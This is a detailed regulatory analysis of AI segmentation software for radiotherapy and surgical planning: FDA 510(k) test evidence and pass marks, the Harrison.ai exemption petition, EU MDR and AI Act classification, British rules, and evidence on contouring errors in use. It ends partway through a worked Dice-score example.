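Companies publish either a summary of each 510(k) or a statement offering more information on request. Siemens' summary for the April 2026 version of AI-Rad Companion Organs RT shows what a QKB application contains.

The software outlines listed structures on CT and magnetic resonance (MR) scans, and trained professionals must review and edit the outlines in other software before using them to plan treatment. Users can accept or reject the results on a preview screen but can't edit them there, and a hospital can choose to skip that screen. Siemens cites its own version from March 2025 as the predicate, along with three reference devices, including AutoContour and VBrain, which the FDA had cleared for radiotherapy in 2021.

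| Part of the test | Cases | Where the scans came from |
|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | 469 | North and South America, Europe, Asia, Australia |
| Male pelvis on MR | 153 | United States, Europe, Australia |
| Brain organs on MR | 46 | United States; 20 of unknown origin |
| Brain metastases on MR | 60, with 266 metastases | 30 from Switzerland, 11 from the United States, 19 unknown |

Elsewhere, the same summary gives 517 CT cases and 30 metastasis cases. The table's figures are probably right, since the metastasis scans listed by origin add up to 60 and Varian gives 469 and 60 for its related product. The discrepancy is still a sloppy mistake in the main public record of the tests.

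Experienced annotators drew the reference standard by hand, with radiologists or radiation oncologists as mentors. A board-certified radiation oncologist then reviewed and corrected each outline. Siemens does not report how much the annotators differed.

It states that the training and test data were independent, but for brain organs, scans from one public collection appear in both. The brain-organ test is therefore weaker evidence of how the software performs at new hospitals than the metastasis test, whose listed sources do not overlap with those of the training scans.

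For metastases, Siemens set its limits with VBrain as the benchmark:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dice for each metastasis | At least 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Share of metastases found | At least 85% | 86% |
| False metastases per scan | At most 5 | 1.75 |
| 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance | At most 2.94 mm | 1.6 mm |

These results are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals. That makes the test strict for Dice and the share of metastases found, where higher is better, but lenient for errors, where the upper end matters. This probably did not affect the outcome, because the averages of 1.93 false metastases and 1.67 mm are also well within the limits. On average the model found 91% of the metastases, a respectable result given that more than two thirds of them were no larger than 0.25 ml, or about 8 mm across, but a radiotherapy team still has to look for the ones it missed.

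The organ results are less informative. For the pelvis and brain, the summary lists the pass marks, such as a Dice score of 0.81 for the bladder outline, and states that the software did at least as well as the comparison, but it doesn't give the software's actual scores. Siemens did no clinical tests, which the FDA often does not require for this kind of software.

### How low a pass mark can be

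Radformation used minimum Dice scores of 0.80 for large structures, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.50 for small ones in AutoContour's March 2026 clearance, according to Innolitics. The Chinese company Manteia used the same minimums for AccuContour 4.0, according to the January 2026 summary reproduced by Innolitics. Lower minimums for small structures make sense because the same boundary error lowers Dice more when the structure is small. But a mask that lies wholly inside a large organ and covers two thirds of it scores exactly 0.80, so a model could miss a third of the organ and still pass.

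Most models do much better than this. AutoContour averaged a Dice score of 0.91 for large structures on CT. AccuContour scored 0.92 for the lower jaw, which needed only 0.50 because Manteia counted it as a small structure. Radformation and Manteia also had experts rate the outlines from 1 to 5, which helps catch errors that Dice scores don't show.

A low pass mark for one product can also lead to a low pass mark for another. For the cornea, retina and cochlea, Siemens took AutoContour's pass mark of 0.50 as its reference value and subtracted 0.10, so its own software needed only 0.40. AutoContour's actual score would have been a better benchmark than its pass mark.

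Siemens' new outlines for two coronary arteries had mean Dice scores of only 0.28 and 0.27, but they passed because other methods also do badly on these arteries. The outlines were on average about 4 to 5 mm from the reference, and the arteries are only a few millimetres wide. Such an outline may still help to keep radiation away from that part of the heart, but it does not show the vessel accurately.

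Varian instead required a structure to pass at least two of three tests: a Dice score no more than a set margin worse than the reference device's, an average surface distance that met the same kind of limit, and an average user rating of at least 3 out of 4. The right coronary artery failed on Dice, with 0.27 against 0.38, but passed on distance, so Varian could still include it if users rated it highly enough.

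Varian's summary discloses more about who was in the test. It gives results by scanner maker, slice thickness and sex, and reports no notable differences. But the patient's age was unknown for 395 of the 469 CT scans, and only seven were known to come from people aged 50 or under. Varian warns that outlines for patients under 50 may need more careful review.

### Mimics Medical and printed models

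Materialise's Mimics Medical is an older and simpler surgical example. The FDA cleared it in March 2019 under product code LLZ. Users segment scans, measure anatomy, plan cuts and export models for a 3D printer. The predicate was a 2008 version of Mimics built from the same code.

Innolitics' *Mimics Medical* reproduces the summary. Materialise compared the geometry of its digital models with the predicate's, then compared printed models with the digital ones. Materialise reports that the deviations were "within the acceptance criteria" but gives neither the criteria nor the number of cases, so a surgeon cannot tell from the summary whether a typical error was 0.2 mm or 2 mm.

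The tests also don't detect segmentation errors, because a printer can copy an incorrect digital model perfectly. A company that sells printed kidneys should therefore also compare the digital model with expert outlines. The Mimics clearance covers printed models for diagnostic use in orthopaedic, maxillofacial and cardiovascular applications, which do not include the kidney.

### Clearance counts and review times

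Innolitics had counted 46 clearances under QKB by June 2026. AI Contouring in July and a new version of AutoContour in August bring the total to at least 48. Across radiology as a whole, the FDA cleared at least 255 AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The average QKB review has taken 158 days, according to 510k Database, but individual cases vary widely. The table uses dates from FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, clearance letters and the two websites that republish FDA records.

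| Product | Code | Cleared | Days from receipt to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRISeg, first version | QIH | December 2024 | 113 |
| IRISeg, with manual segmentation of MR scans | QIH | December 2025 | 190 |
| AccuContour 4.0 | QKB | January 2026 | 268 |
| Seg Pro V3 | QKB | January 2026 | 275 |
| AutoContour V5 | QKB | March 2026 | 30 |
| Contour ProtégéAI+ | QKB | March 2026 | 179 |
| AI-Rad Companion Organs RT | QKB | April 2026 | 240 |
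| AI Contouring | QKB | July 2026 | 81 |
| AutoContour V6 | QKB | August 2026 | 28 |
| Ceevra Reveal 4 | QIH | August 2026 | 103 |

These are calendar days and include any time a company spends answering the FDA's questions. The two AutoContour reviews were probably Special 510(k)s, a quicker route for some changes to a company's own cleared device. The FDA aims to finish these reviews in 30 days. AI Contouring reused algorithms that the FDA had already reviewed in other products. A company with its first segmentation product has neither advantage and should allow six to nine months after submission.

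### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells AI for reading X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered the four regulations for detection, diagnosis and triage but not 892.2050, so it would not have exempted segmentation software.

A company would have needed one earlier clearance to use the exemption. Triage software would have needed a clearance for triage, while the other three types would have needed a clearance for any one of the three. Companies would still have had to meet the special controls, monitor their products after release and supply them only to sites that train users.

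If the FDA had agreed, a company with a cleared product for detecting lung nodules could have launched software to find kidney tumours without a review, while a rival would still have needed a 510(k) even for software that only outlined tumours doctors had already found.

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post written after the decision, Harrison.ai argues that slow regulation keeps useful tools from American patients. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Its main complaint is that a system that expects detailed evidence for each finding is poorly suited to software that looks for more than 100 findings at once.

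The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition (RSNA, 2026). It argued that success with one product does not carry over to another, since models for mammograms and lung CT involve different images, patients and errors. It also warned that AI can miss a finding without any sign of a malfunction.

The American College of Radiology (2026) took a middle position and set out conditions in case the FDA agreed to the exemption. Its members feared that the work of checking products would shift to hospitals, which are not paid separately for it, and that small practices could not do it. The college also pointed out that 510(k) summaries are the main public source on how these products perform, and exempt products would not have them. The summaries have gaps, but they let buyers see results such as a score of 0.28 for an artery outline.

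The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. One factor the agency considers when deciding on exemptions is whether users would notice changes that make a device less safe. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images too. The FDA replied that doctors often need a biopsy to tell whether the software is right about a cancer on a mammogram.

That answer is convincing for diagnosis but would be weaker for organ outlines, since a doctor can usually check a kidney's outline against the scan. If the FDA considers exempting radiology AI again, simple organ outlines would be a better place to start, although hurried reviewers do miss errors in them.

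According to the FDA's letter, the agency put every 510(k) under one detection or diagnosis code on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA takes this as evidence that an earlier clearance does not guarantee good testing the next time, while Harrison.ai thinks it shows that the agency should reconsider its expectations.

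Both could be right, and the figure alone is not enough to decide between them. But it undermines the petition's central condition, because one clearance was supposed to show that a company could be trusted to test its next product without review. Harrison.ai's fallback proposal is more promising. It would let companies rely mainly on tests of the software alone instead of large reader studies. The American College of Radiology was open to something similar for exempted devices, provided users are qualified to read the images without help.

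### A plan for the kidney program

The company should submit two applications under 892.2050, one for surgery and one for radiotherapy. The products need different predicates and test scans, and different FDA teams handled IRISeg and the recent radiotherapy products. Separate applications also keep a dispute about tumour outlines from delaying the simpler radiotherapy product.

For surgery, the main code is QIH, with LLZ for the drawing tools, and IRISeg is the obvious predicate. The intended use could read:

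> This software helps surgeons plan kidney operations in adults. On contrast CT scans with slices up to 3 mm thick, it drafts outlines of the kidneys and of diagnosed tumours that the user selects. Users must check and correct every outline. The software does not detect or diagnose tumours.

The company should change the program to match this statement. The model currently marks every kidney tumour it finds. In the surgical version, it should outline a diagnosed tumour only after the user clicks on it. This would make the claim about "diagnosed tumours" much more credible than a sentence in the manual would.

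Tumour outlines are still the riskiest part of the application, because IRISeg's model does not make them. Siemens' software for outlining brain metastases is a helpful precedent, but it is for radiotherapy. Before paying for the full test, the company should ask the FDA, through its Q-Submission programme for advance feedback, whether it would accept IRISeg as the predicate for this function. If not, the company can leave tumours to the manual tools in its first release and add its own model's outlines later.

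The 100 test scans from the labelling project are a good start, since three radiologists outlined each one without seeing a model's proposal. The company should add scans from American hospitals if it has none. It will need an argument like the one in Manteia's summary, which compares the test patients with the US population by sex and race, and the scanners with those in American clinics.

| Part of the test | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
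|---|---|---|
| Scans | Contrast CT from before kidney operations | Radiotherapy planning CT, with and without contrast |
| Structures | Kidneys and selected tumours | Kidneys only |
| Main measures | Dice, and distance errors at the tumour's edge | Dice, surface distance, and change in kidney dose |
| Groups to report | Tumour size, slice thickness, scanner maker, age, sex | Contrast, slice thickness, scanner maker, age, sex |
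| Test with users | Surgeons check masks that contain planted errors | Staff correct outlines in their usual planning software |

For surgery, the company should base its pass marks on what surgeons need and how closely its three radiologists agree, even though older products passed with lower ones. A reasonable target for the kidney is a mean Dice score whose lower confidence limit is at least 0.95. For tumours, the company should count serious failures as well as averaging the scores. If the model outlines 96 of 100 selected tumours acceptably, the true rate could be from about 90% to 99%, and the labelling should state that range.

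It should also have several users click on each tumour in different places. If the mask changes a lot depending on where the user clicks, a good average score from one careful user is weak evidence that other users will get accurate masks.

For radiotherapy, the product code is QKB, and a cleared product such as AutoContour or Contour+ can be the predicate. The company should leave out tumours, because the kidneys are organs at risk in this use and the wording can exclude lesions. The reference device in Varian's summary scored 0.93 for the left kidney and 0.91 for the right, which are realistic benchmarks.

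The company cannot simply reuse the surgical test. The scans in that test show kidneys with tumours, mostly with contrast, whereas many radiotherapy patients have healthy kidneys and planning scans without contrast. The company should also calculate the kidney dose from both the model's outlines and the experts', and radiation oncologists should agree before the test how large a difference is acceptable. A 2 mm error in an outline could change the treatment plan if it is beside the target, but may have no effect far from the beam.

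## Classifying a segmentation product in the European Union and Britain

The company preparing two American applications for the kidney program also wants to sell both products in Europe. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's product codes, so the company classifies each product by applying general rules to its intended purpose, and a notified body checks the result for anything above class I. Class IIb is the best answer for both the surgical and the radiotherapy product, although a strict reading of the main rule could put them in class III, and a competitor has aimed for IIa. Great Britain still uses older rules, under which some makers have put auto-contouring software in class I.

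### Rule 11

Rule 11 is in Annex VIII of the MDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group divides it into three parts:

- **11a** covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. This software is in class IIa, unless those decisions may cause serious harm to someone's health or a surgical intervention (class IIb), or death or irreversible harm (class III).
- **11b** covers software intended only to monitor physiological processes, such as breathing. It is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
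- **11c** puts all other software in class I.

Part 11a applies to nearly all software with a medical purpose. The group's examples of class I software are an app that calculates a woman's fertile days to help her conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder. Software that produces a mask for planning an operation has little in common with either, so the clinical versions of the kidney program cannot be in class I. Part 11b doesn't fit them either. Even if a hospital uses the program to follow a tumour's growth, doctors will use the measurements to decide on treatment, so 11a still applies.

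### The guidance table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sorts medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the information matters to the decision. The Medical Device Coordination Group matched the forum's categories to the MDR's classes:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
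|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the forum's framework, a condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it aids treatment or diagnosis, or guides the next step, and "informs" management if it only offers options or background. The first two categories are hard to separate, since a surgeon who plans next week's operation from a mask will also act on it soon.

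In the worked examples, software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation is in class IIa, because it informs the management of cancer, "a critical disease". An app that detects an abnormal heartbeat and guides a doctor's diagnosis is in class IIb. Software that analyses images to diagnose acute stroke, so that doctors can decide on treatment, is in class III.

A specialist's involvement can also lower the class in the EU, although a clinician's review doesn't stop segmentation software from being a device. For example, software for treating depression is in class III, under a separate rule for closed-loop systems, if it adapts the therapy using its own diagnostic feedback, but in class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy after seeing the software's result.

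### Why a literal reading leads to class III

If the kidney program's mask misses part of a tumour, the surgeon may leave cancer behind and the patient may die. Rule 11 sets no minimum probability for "may cause death". Irreversible harm also puts software in class III, and kidney tissue removed by surgery or destroyed by radiation does not grow back. On this reading, almost all software that guides cancer treatment belongs in class III.

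This would leave very little cancer software in the lower classes, even though IIa is the rule's starting point. It also contradicts the guidance, which puts software that ranks chemotherapy options in class IIa even though a bad choice can kill a patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group explains that Rule 11 was partly meant to mirror the international framework, and this supports using the table.

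A late draft of the group's 2025 revision goes further and applies the higher classes only if decisions based on incorrect information are "reasonably likely" to have such an impact. A manufacturer who wants to rely on that wording should check that the published version keeps it. Even if it does, the guidance isn't binding, the group calls its table illustrative, and the Court of Justice could prefer the literal reading.

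The table is still the better guide for most products, but the stroke example suggests that a doctor's involvement doesn't always keep software out of class III, since doctors make the treatment decision there too. The difference may be that a stroke team has minutes to act, whereas a surgeon planning a partial nephrectomy usually has days to compare the mask with the scan.

If the company and its notified body disagree about the class, the dispute goes to the national authority where the company is registered, under Article 51 of the MDR. Discovering a disagreement early costs much less, so the company should write down its reasoning, including the case for a higher class, and ask the notified body for its view before finishing the clinical evaluation.

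### The surgical planner, step by step

The program's intended purpose is the one the company wrote for the FDA, which is to draft outlines of the kidneys and of diagnosed tumours that the user selects, for surgeons to check and correct.

1. *Does the software drive another device?* No. According to Fimea, software that drives a device or influences its use takes that device's class, while independent software is classified in its own right. The planner only shows masks on a screen, so it is independent.
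2. *Which part of Rule 11 applies?* Part 11a, because surgeons use the masks to make decisions about treatment.
3. *How serious is the condition?* Critical. The guidance treats cancer that way, and the intended purpose doesn't exclude aggressive tumours. Some kidney tumours are benign, but the company can't base the class on its luckiest patients.
4. *What does the information do?* It drives clinical management. The mask helps the surgeon decide where to cut, but the surgeon makes the plan and can check the mask against the scan.
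5. *Does the result fit the text of the rule?* The table gives class IIb. That fits the exception for a "surgical intervention", since a patient whose surgeon leaves part of a tumour behind may need a second operation.

A company whose main selling point is that its product helps surgeons decide where to cut would find it hard to argue for class IIa on the grounds that the mask is only background information.

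Small changes to the product can change its class. If the program sent a cutting path straight to a surgical robot, it would be much closer to treating the patient, and the company should expect class III. If it searched scans for unreported tumours, the class would depend on whether it helped a radiologist make a diagnosis (IIb) or made the diagnosis itself (III). A version that only measured harmless cysts could be in class IIa.

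### The radiotherapy product

In radiotherapy, the program outlines only the kidneys, as organs at risk. The patients' condition is critical because they have cancer, and the outlines drive the treatment plan, so the table again places the program in class IIb.

The case for class IIa is stronger here than in surgery. The program doesn't outline the tumour, and a company could argue that the relevant danger is kidney damage, which is serious but not critical. However, radiation damage can be irreversible, which leads to class III under the literal reading. It would be odd to rely on the table to avoid class III and then describe the patient's condition so narrowly that the product also avoids IIb.

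Rule 9 separately places devices in class IIb if they control or directly influence a machine that gives therapeutic radiation. The Medical Device Coordination Group includes treatment planning systems because they calculate the dose. A separate contouring program is one step further from the machine, since staff correct its outlines and then calculate the dose with other software. If the company built the kidney model into a planning system, Rule 9 would apply to that system, and the strictest applicable rule determines a device's class.

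### The classes that marketed products hold

NICE's early assessment of auto-contouring, HTE11, drew on an independent review of 11 products. The review, by Lovell, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning*, lists their regulatory status as of July 2023:

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Organs RT (Siemens) | Class IIb under the MDR |
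| ART-Plan (TheraPanacea) | Class IIb under the MDR |
| AutoContour (Radformation) | Seeking a CE mark in class IIa |
| RayStation (RaySearch) | Class IIb under the old directive |
| MIM Contour ProtégéAI (MIM Software) | Class IIa under the old directive |
| DLCExpert (Mirada), Limbus Contour (Limbus AI), MVision Segmentation Service | Class I under the old directive |
| MRCAT Prostate plus Auto-contouring (Philips) | CE mark, class not stated |
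| INTContour (Carina), OSAIRIS (Addenbrooke's) | Approval for UK use pending |

Both products with a known class under the MDR were in class IIb, which is reasonable evidence for putting the kidney program there. But Radformation was seeking class IIa for software that also outlines organs at risk, so companies interpret Rule 11 differently. The list is more than three years old, and some of these products may have changed class since.

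Three products that outlined organs for radiotherapy were in class I under the directive that preceded the MDR, so their makers could apply the CE mark without a notified body examining the software. RayStation was in class IIb, probably because it is a full planning system with contouring built in.

The MDR lets some of these older products stay on the market until the end of 2028. Their makers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and can't significantly change the product's design or intended purpose in the meantime. A hospital comparing products should ask which law each CE mark refers to, because two products can carry the same mark even though a notified body has reviewed only one of them.

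### A regulated model inside an unregulated viewer

Suppose the company sells its tumour model as a plug-in for a free viewer that is not a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats each medical module as a device that must be assessed according to its own risk class. The plug-in is in class IIb, and the viewer remains unregulated.

The company's evaluation of usability and clinical performance still has to cover the parts of the viewer that the plug-in depends on. It has to test whether the viewer passes on the correct slice spacing, whether its colours hide the edge of a small tumour, and whether users can switch off the warning that a mask is unchecked. Functions with no medical purpose can matter too. If the viewer's patient list opens the wrong scan, the plug-in may segment another patient's kidney, even if it works correctly.

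Updates are the practical problem, because volunteers can release a new version of the viewer at any time. The company should list the versions it has tested and prevent the plug-in from running in any other. It can then test each new version before allowing it.

If the company also offers a volume calculator, which might be in class IIa by itself, it can certify the calculator and the tumour model separately, with clear boundaries and two sets of documents, or sell them together as one class IIb device. A small company will usually find one device easier to manage. Keeping the viewer out of the device makes more sense than separating the calculator, since most changes to menus and file browsers then don't affect the certificate.

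A scanner manufacturer could instead build the model into its CT machine. The notified body might then assess the software as part of the machine, but the manufacturer would still have to consider the software's own purpose when classifying the combination. If the manufacturer later switched on a tumour module in scanners that hospitals already owned, that module would need an assessment too.

### What each class requires

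Every device needs technical documentation, but its class determines how much of that documentation an outside reviewer checks. For the kidney program, the documentation includes the intended purpose, risk analysis, software design, test results, instructions and clinical evaluation.

| Class | Outside review before sale | Regular safety report |
|---|---|---|
| I | None for ordinary software | Updated when necessary |
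| IIa | Notified body audits the quality system and samples the documentation, with at least one device from each category | At least every two years |
| IIb | Same audit; sample includes at least one device from each narrower group of similar devices | Every year |
| III | Same audit, plus the documentation for every device | Every year |

Under the sampling rule, a company with a single segmentation product gains little by arguing for class IIa. If a manufacturer sells 40 similar products, the notified body may examine only a few of them closely, but it will read a single product's file in either class. The main benefit is writing a safety report every two years instead of every year, which hardly justifies a long dispute about Rule 11.

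Class III is much more demanding. The manufacturer has to conduct a clinical investigation, with a few exceptions, and publish a summary of the device's safety and clinical performance. For surgical planning software, the investigation could involve following patients through their operations before the product goes on sale.

The clinical evaluation for medical software has three parts. The company first has to show that the output is clinically relevant, which is easy for the position of a kidney tumour. It then has to show that the software produces that output accurately, using tests like those for the FDA, and finally that the intended users can achieve a useful result with it. In class IIb, stored scans and a study of surgeons correcting masks may be enough, but a claim that the software reduces complications would need evidence from patients.

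The MDR sets no overall deadline for a notified body's review. Averages across all devices are a poor guide because they mix simple software with implants and depend heavily on how many questions the manufacturer has to answer. A company with no previous certificate should allow at least a year after applying, and longer if its quality system is new. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, but it is hard to predict the final bill from the hourly rate alone. The company should ask several notified bodies for a written estimate that covers the audits, documentation review and yearly follow-up.

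### How a device becomes high-risk under the AI Act

Under the AI Act's own definition, an AI medical device is "high-risk" if it needs a notified body's assessment under the MDR and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. In the surgical planner, the AI is the device itself. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

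A segmentation model in class IIa is therefore "high-risk" under the AI Act, as is one in class III. The joint guidance on the two laws, MDCG 2025-6, confirms that the MDR class helps determine a product's status under the AI Act, and that high-risk status doesn't raise the MDR class. Software that only lets people draw outlines by hand may need a notified body, but it isn't an AI system, so the AI Act doesn't apply to it.

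Besides following the rules on training data and labelling, the manufacturer of a high-risk system must build in automatic logging, state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file, and the notified body that assesses the device under the MDR can check the AI requirements in the same procedure. The manufacturer should ask whether its notified body has been assessed for the AI work, since a body competent in medical software may not have been.

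### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026. They will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some recruitment systems.

The change comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records its approval on 16 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval later that month.

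The dispute over medical devices concerned how the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply, as well as when. The Act lists product laws in two sections of Annex I. The duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. For products covered by Section B, the duties have to be introduced through the product laws themselves. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus” on AI* explains that Parliament's amendments of March 2026 would have moved every law in Section A to Section B.

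*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, supported the move. It argued that a company making AI software for cancer pathology already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, so a separate AI assessment would repeat that work without adding a meaningful safety check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into the MDR would not close the gap.

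Both positions are overstated. The AI Act already allows a single file and a single assessment, so there is less duplication than the association suggests. The Act's explicit rules on labelling are also useful for segmentation, because a notified body could otherwise approve a product on the basis of a good test score without asking who drew the reference masks. But devices in Section B would still need risk management, clinical evidence and outside review under the MDR, so patients would still have protection.

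Parliament didn't get its way in the deal of 7 May, which kept medical devices under the high-risk requirements but exempted industrial AI after pressure from Germany, according to MedTech Europe (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. That is mostly fair for segmentation products, although the Omnibus also extended the Act's rules on real-world testing to medical devices.

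The extra time is useful partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had one such standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still in development.

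If the company applies to a notified body in January 2027 and the review takes 18 months, it could have its certificate in July 2028, just before the duties begin. But it should not rely on being exempt as an existing product. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk systems already on the market only until their design changes significantly, and a retrained model with new functions could easily count as such a change. The company should also check the cut-off date for existing products in the amended text.

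### The proposed revision of the MDR

The European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, could change both the class of a segmentation product and its position under the AI Act. The Commission says weaknesses in the current rules reduce the availability of devices and hold back innovation, especially among small manufacturers. According to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the main changes include looser classification rules for some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification and more predictable review times.

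The Commission wants to rewrite Rule 11, among other rules, so that more low-risk software can avoid the higher classes. A product that measures harmless cysts is more likely to benefit than one that guides cancer surgery. The final wording could also settle the argument about "may cause death", which would help every company in this field. Until the text is final, companies should classify their products under the current Rule 11, but they could ask their notified bodies how the proposed wording would affect those products.

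The proposal also brings back the move to Section B. Its full title, reproduced in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics/Simplification*, includes an amendment to the list of product laws annexed to the AI Act. The May deal therefore settled the question only for the Omnibus. A manufacturer could spend 2027 preparing for the AI Act's requirements and then find that the EU has moved them into the MDR. Most of that work would still be useful, since good records of training data and human oversight help under either law.

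Parliament is now due to vote on its position in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica. Earlier in the year, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that Parliament was aiming for early 2027. As of early December 2026, Rule 11 is unchanged and the MDR is still in Section A.

### British classes

Great Britain has the same four class names as the EU but no Rule 11. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still use the old directive's rules, which put active diagnostic devices in class IIa in certain cases, such as when they allow direct diagnosis of vital processes. Under the same rules, devices that fit no other rule are in class I. The surgical planner displays anatomy but does not diagnose, so it could well be in class I in Britain and class IIb in the EU.

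The radiotherapy product is harder to classify. The British rules also put devices that directly influence a radiotherapy machine in class IIb, and the manufacturers in Lovell and colleagues' review put auto-contouring products in three classes under the directive. A manufacturer could argue for class I if the product is a separate program whose contours staff must correct, but class I would be a poor choice for software that passes contours directly into dose planning.

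For a class I device, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the rules, applies the UKCA mark and registers with the MHRA. Higher classes need a review by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Manufacturers based abroad must also appoint a local representative. Northern Ireland follows the MDR, so the planner would be in class IIb there even if it were in class I in Great Britain.

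The British government plans to end most of this difference. In 2022 it said it would classify medical software using the international framework on which the EU's table is based, which would move many class I programs into higher classes. A company that relies on class I should check whether the new rules are in force before each major release, and should collect evidence that would satisfy an approved body.

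A company with an EU certificate may not need a separate British assessment. Under rules made in 2023, Britain accepts MDR-compliant devices until 30 June 2030, and many devices certified under the old directive until 2028 at the latest. In 2025 the MHRA announced plans to consult on accepting the CE mark indefinitely. It has also planned a shorter route for devices authorised in Australia, Canada or the United States. A company with only a 510(k) should ask the MHRA whether AI software can use that route before planning a launch around it.

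Legal permission to sell a product doesn't guarantee that the NHS will buy it. NICE's assessment included only products that met the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover matters such as clinical safety and data protection, or products whose manufacturers were working towards the required mark and that met all the other criteria. A hospital may well ask a class I manufacturer for the same test results that a notified body would want.

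### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise the government on future rules. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). This suggests that few of those most interested in the subject would defend the present rules, but it doesn't measure public opinion, because people who answer such a call tend to have strong views.

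The commission published its final report on 10 September 2026, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). It recommended a staged rollout for new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, as summarised in MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the staged authorisation to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain.

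These recommendations are advice to the government and do not change any product's class, but staged authorisation would suit the surgical planner well. The MHRA could, for example, first allow the planner in five hospitals where surgeons make their usual plan before opening the mask, then extend the permission once the hospitals had reported how often the mask was wrong. A class I declaration requires no such trial before the software is used for patients, and a class IIb review happens mostly before anyone knows how the software performs in ordinary use.

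## Errors, model updates and monitoring after release

Most of the evidence on segmentation software in ordinary use comes from radiotherapy, where departments can compare the software's outlines with the corrected versions used for treatment. Staff save a lot of time and accept most outlines with little or no change. But they leave in place much of the error they are supposed to correct, and regulators learn of few of these errors.

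### Time saved and outlines corrected

The 2023 review for NICE by Lovell and colleagues is a useful baseline. They found 79 reports on 11 products, 52 of which were only conference abstracts, and extracted results from 15 of the reports. Most automatic outlines were ready to use or needed minor edits. In a breast cancer study of RayStation, 72% of organ outlines needed no correction and 26% needed minor corrections. The software did worse on outlines of the target, where the figures were 14% and 71%.

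Some outlines always needed major editing or were unusable, mostly those of small structures such as the optic nerves. Kidney outlines were good, with an average Dice score above 0.9 in a comparison of five products. But the maker of the product INTContour warned the reviewers that software can mistake the bladder for a kidney.

Reported time savings depend heavily on whether the researchers counted the time spent correcting the software's outlines. In one study of Limbus Contour, head and neck outlines took 26.6 minutes by hand and 0.6 with the software, but the 0.6 minutes excluded editing. In another study of the same product, outlining the bladder and rectum took 15 minutes by hand and 6.1 with the software, including editing, a saving of 59%. More recently, *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* reported that outlining ten head and neck organs took 21.2 minutes by hand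 and 9.25 with AI and corrections, a saving of 56%. A department could plan on saving about half the time on head and neck cases but less on some others, since one study in the NICE review found a saving of only 17% for rectal cancer.

The review also found large gaps in the evidence. It found no published cost-effectiveness studies, and of its 15 studies, only five compared radiation doses, only three were British, and only one covered the abdomen. None of the 15 reported harm to patients, most likely because a clinician had to approve every outline.

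*Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning-based autosegmentation software* provides some of the missing data on abdominal organs, using scans of 111 patients. For livers, the median Dice score was between 0.92 and 0.95 in all four products, yet 8% to 12% of the outlines were classed as outliers. In *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto-contouring tool*, failures were rare but often affected the spinal cord and optic nerves, where too much radiation can paralyse or blind a patient.

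### How a Dice score of 0.99 can hide a missed tumour

Suppose a kidney tumour measures 60 ml, including a 1 ml tongue that grows into the surrounding fat. The model outlines the other 59 ml perfectly but misses the tongue.

Dice = 2 × 59 / (60 + 59) = 118/119 = 0.992

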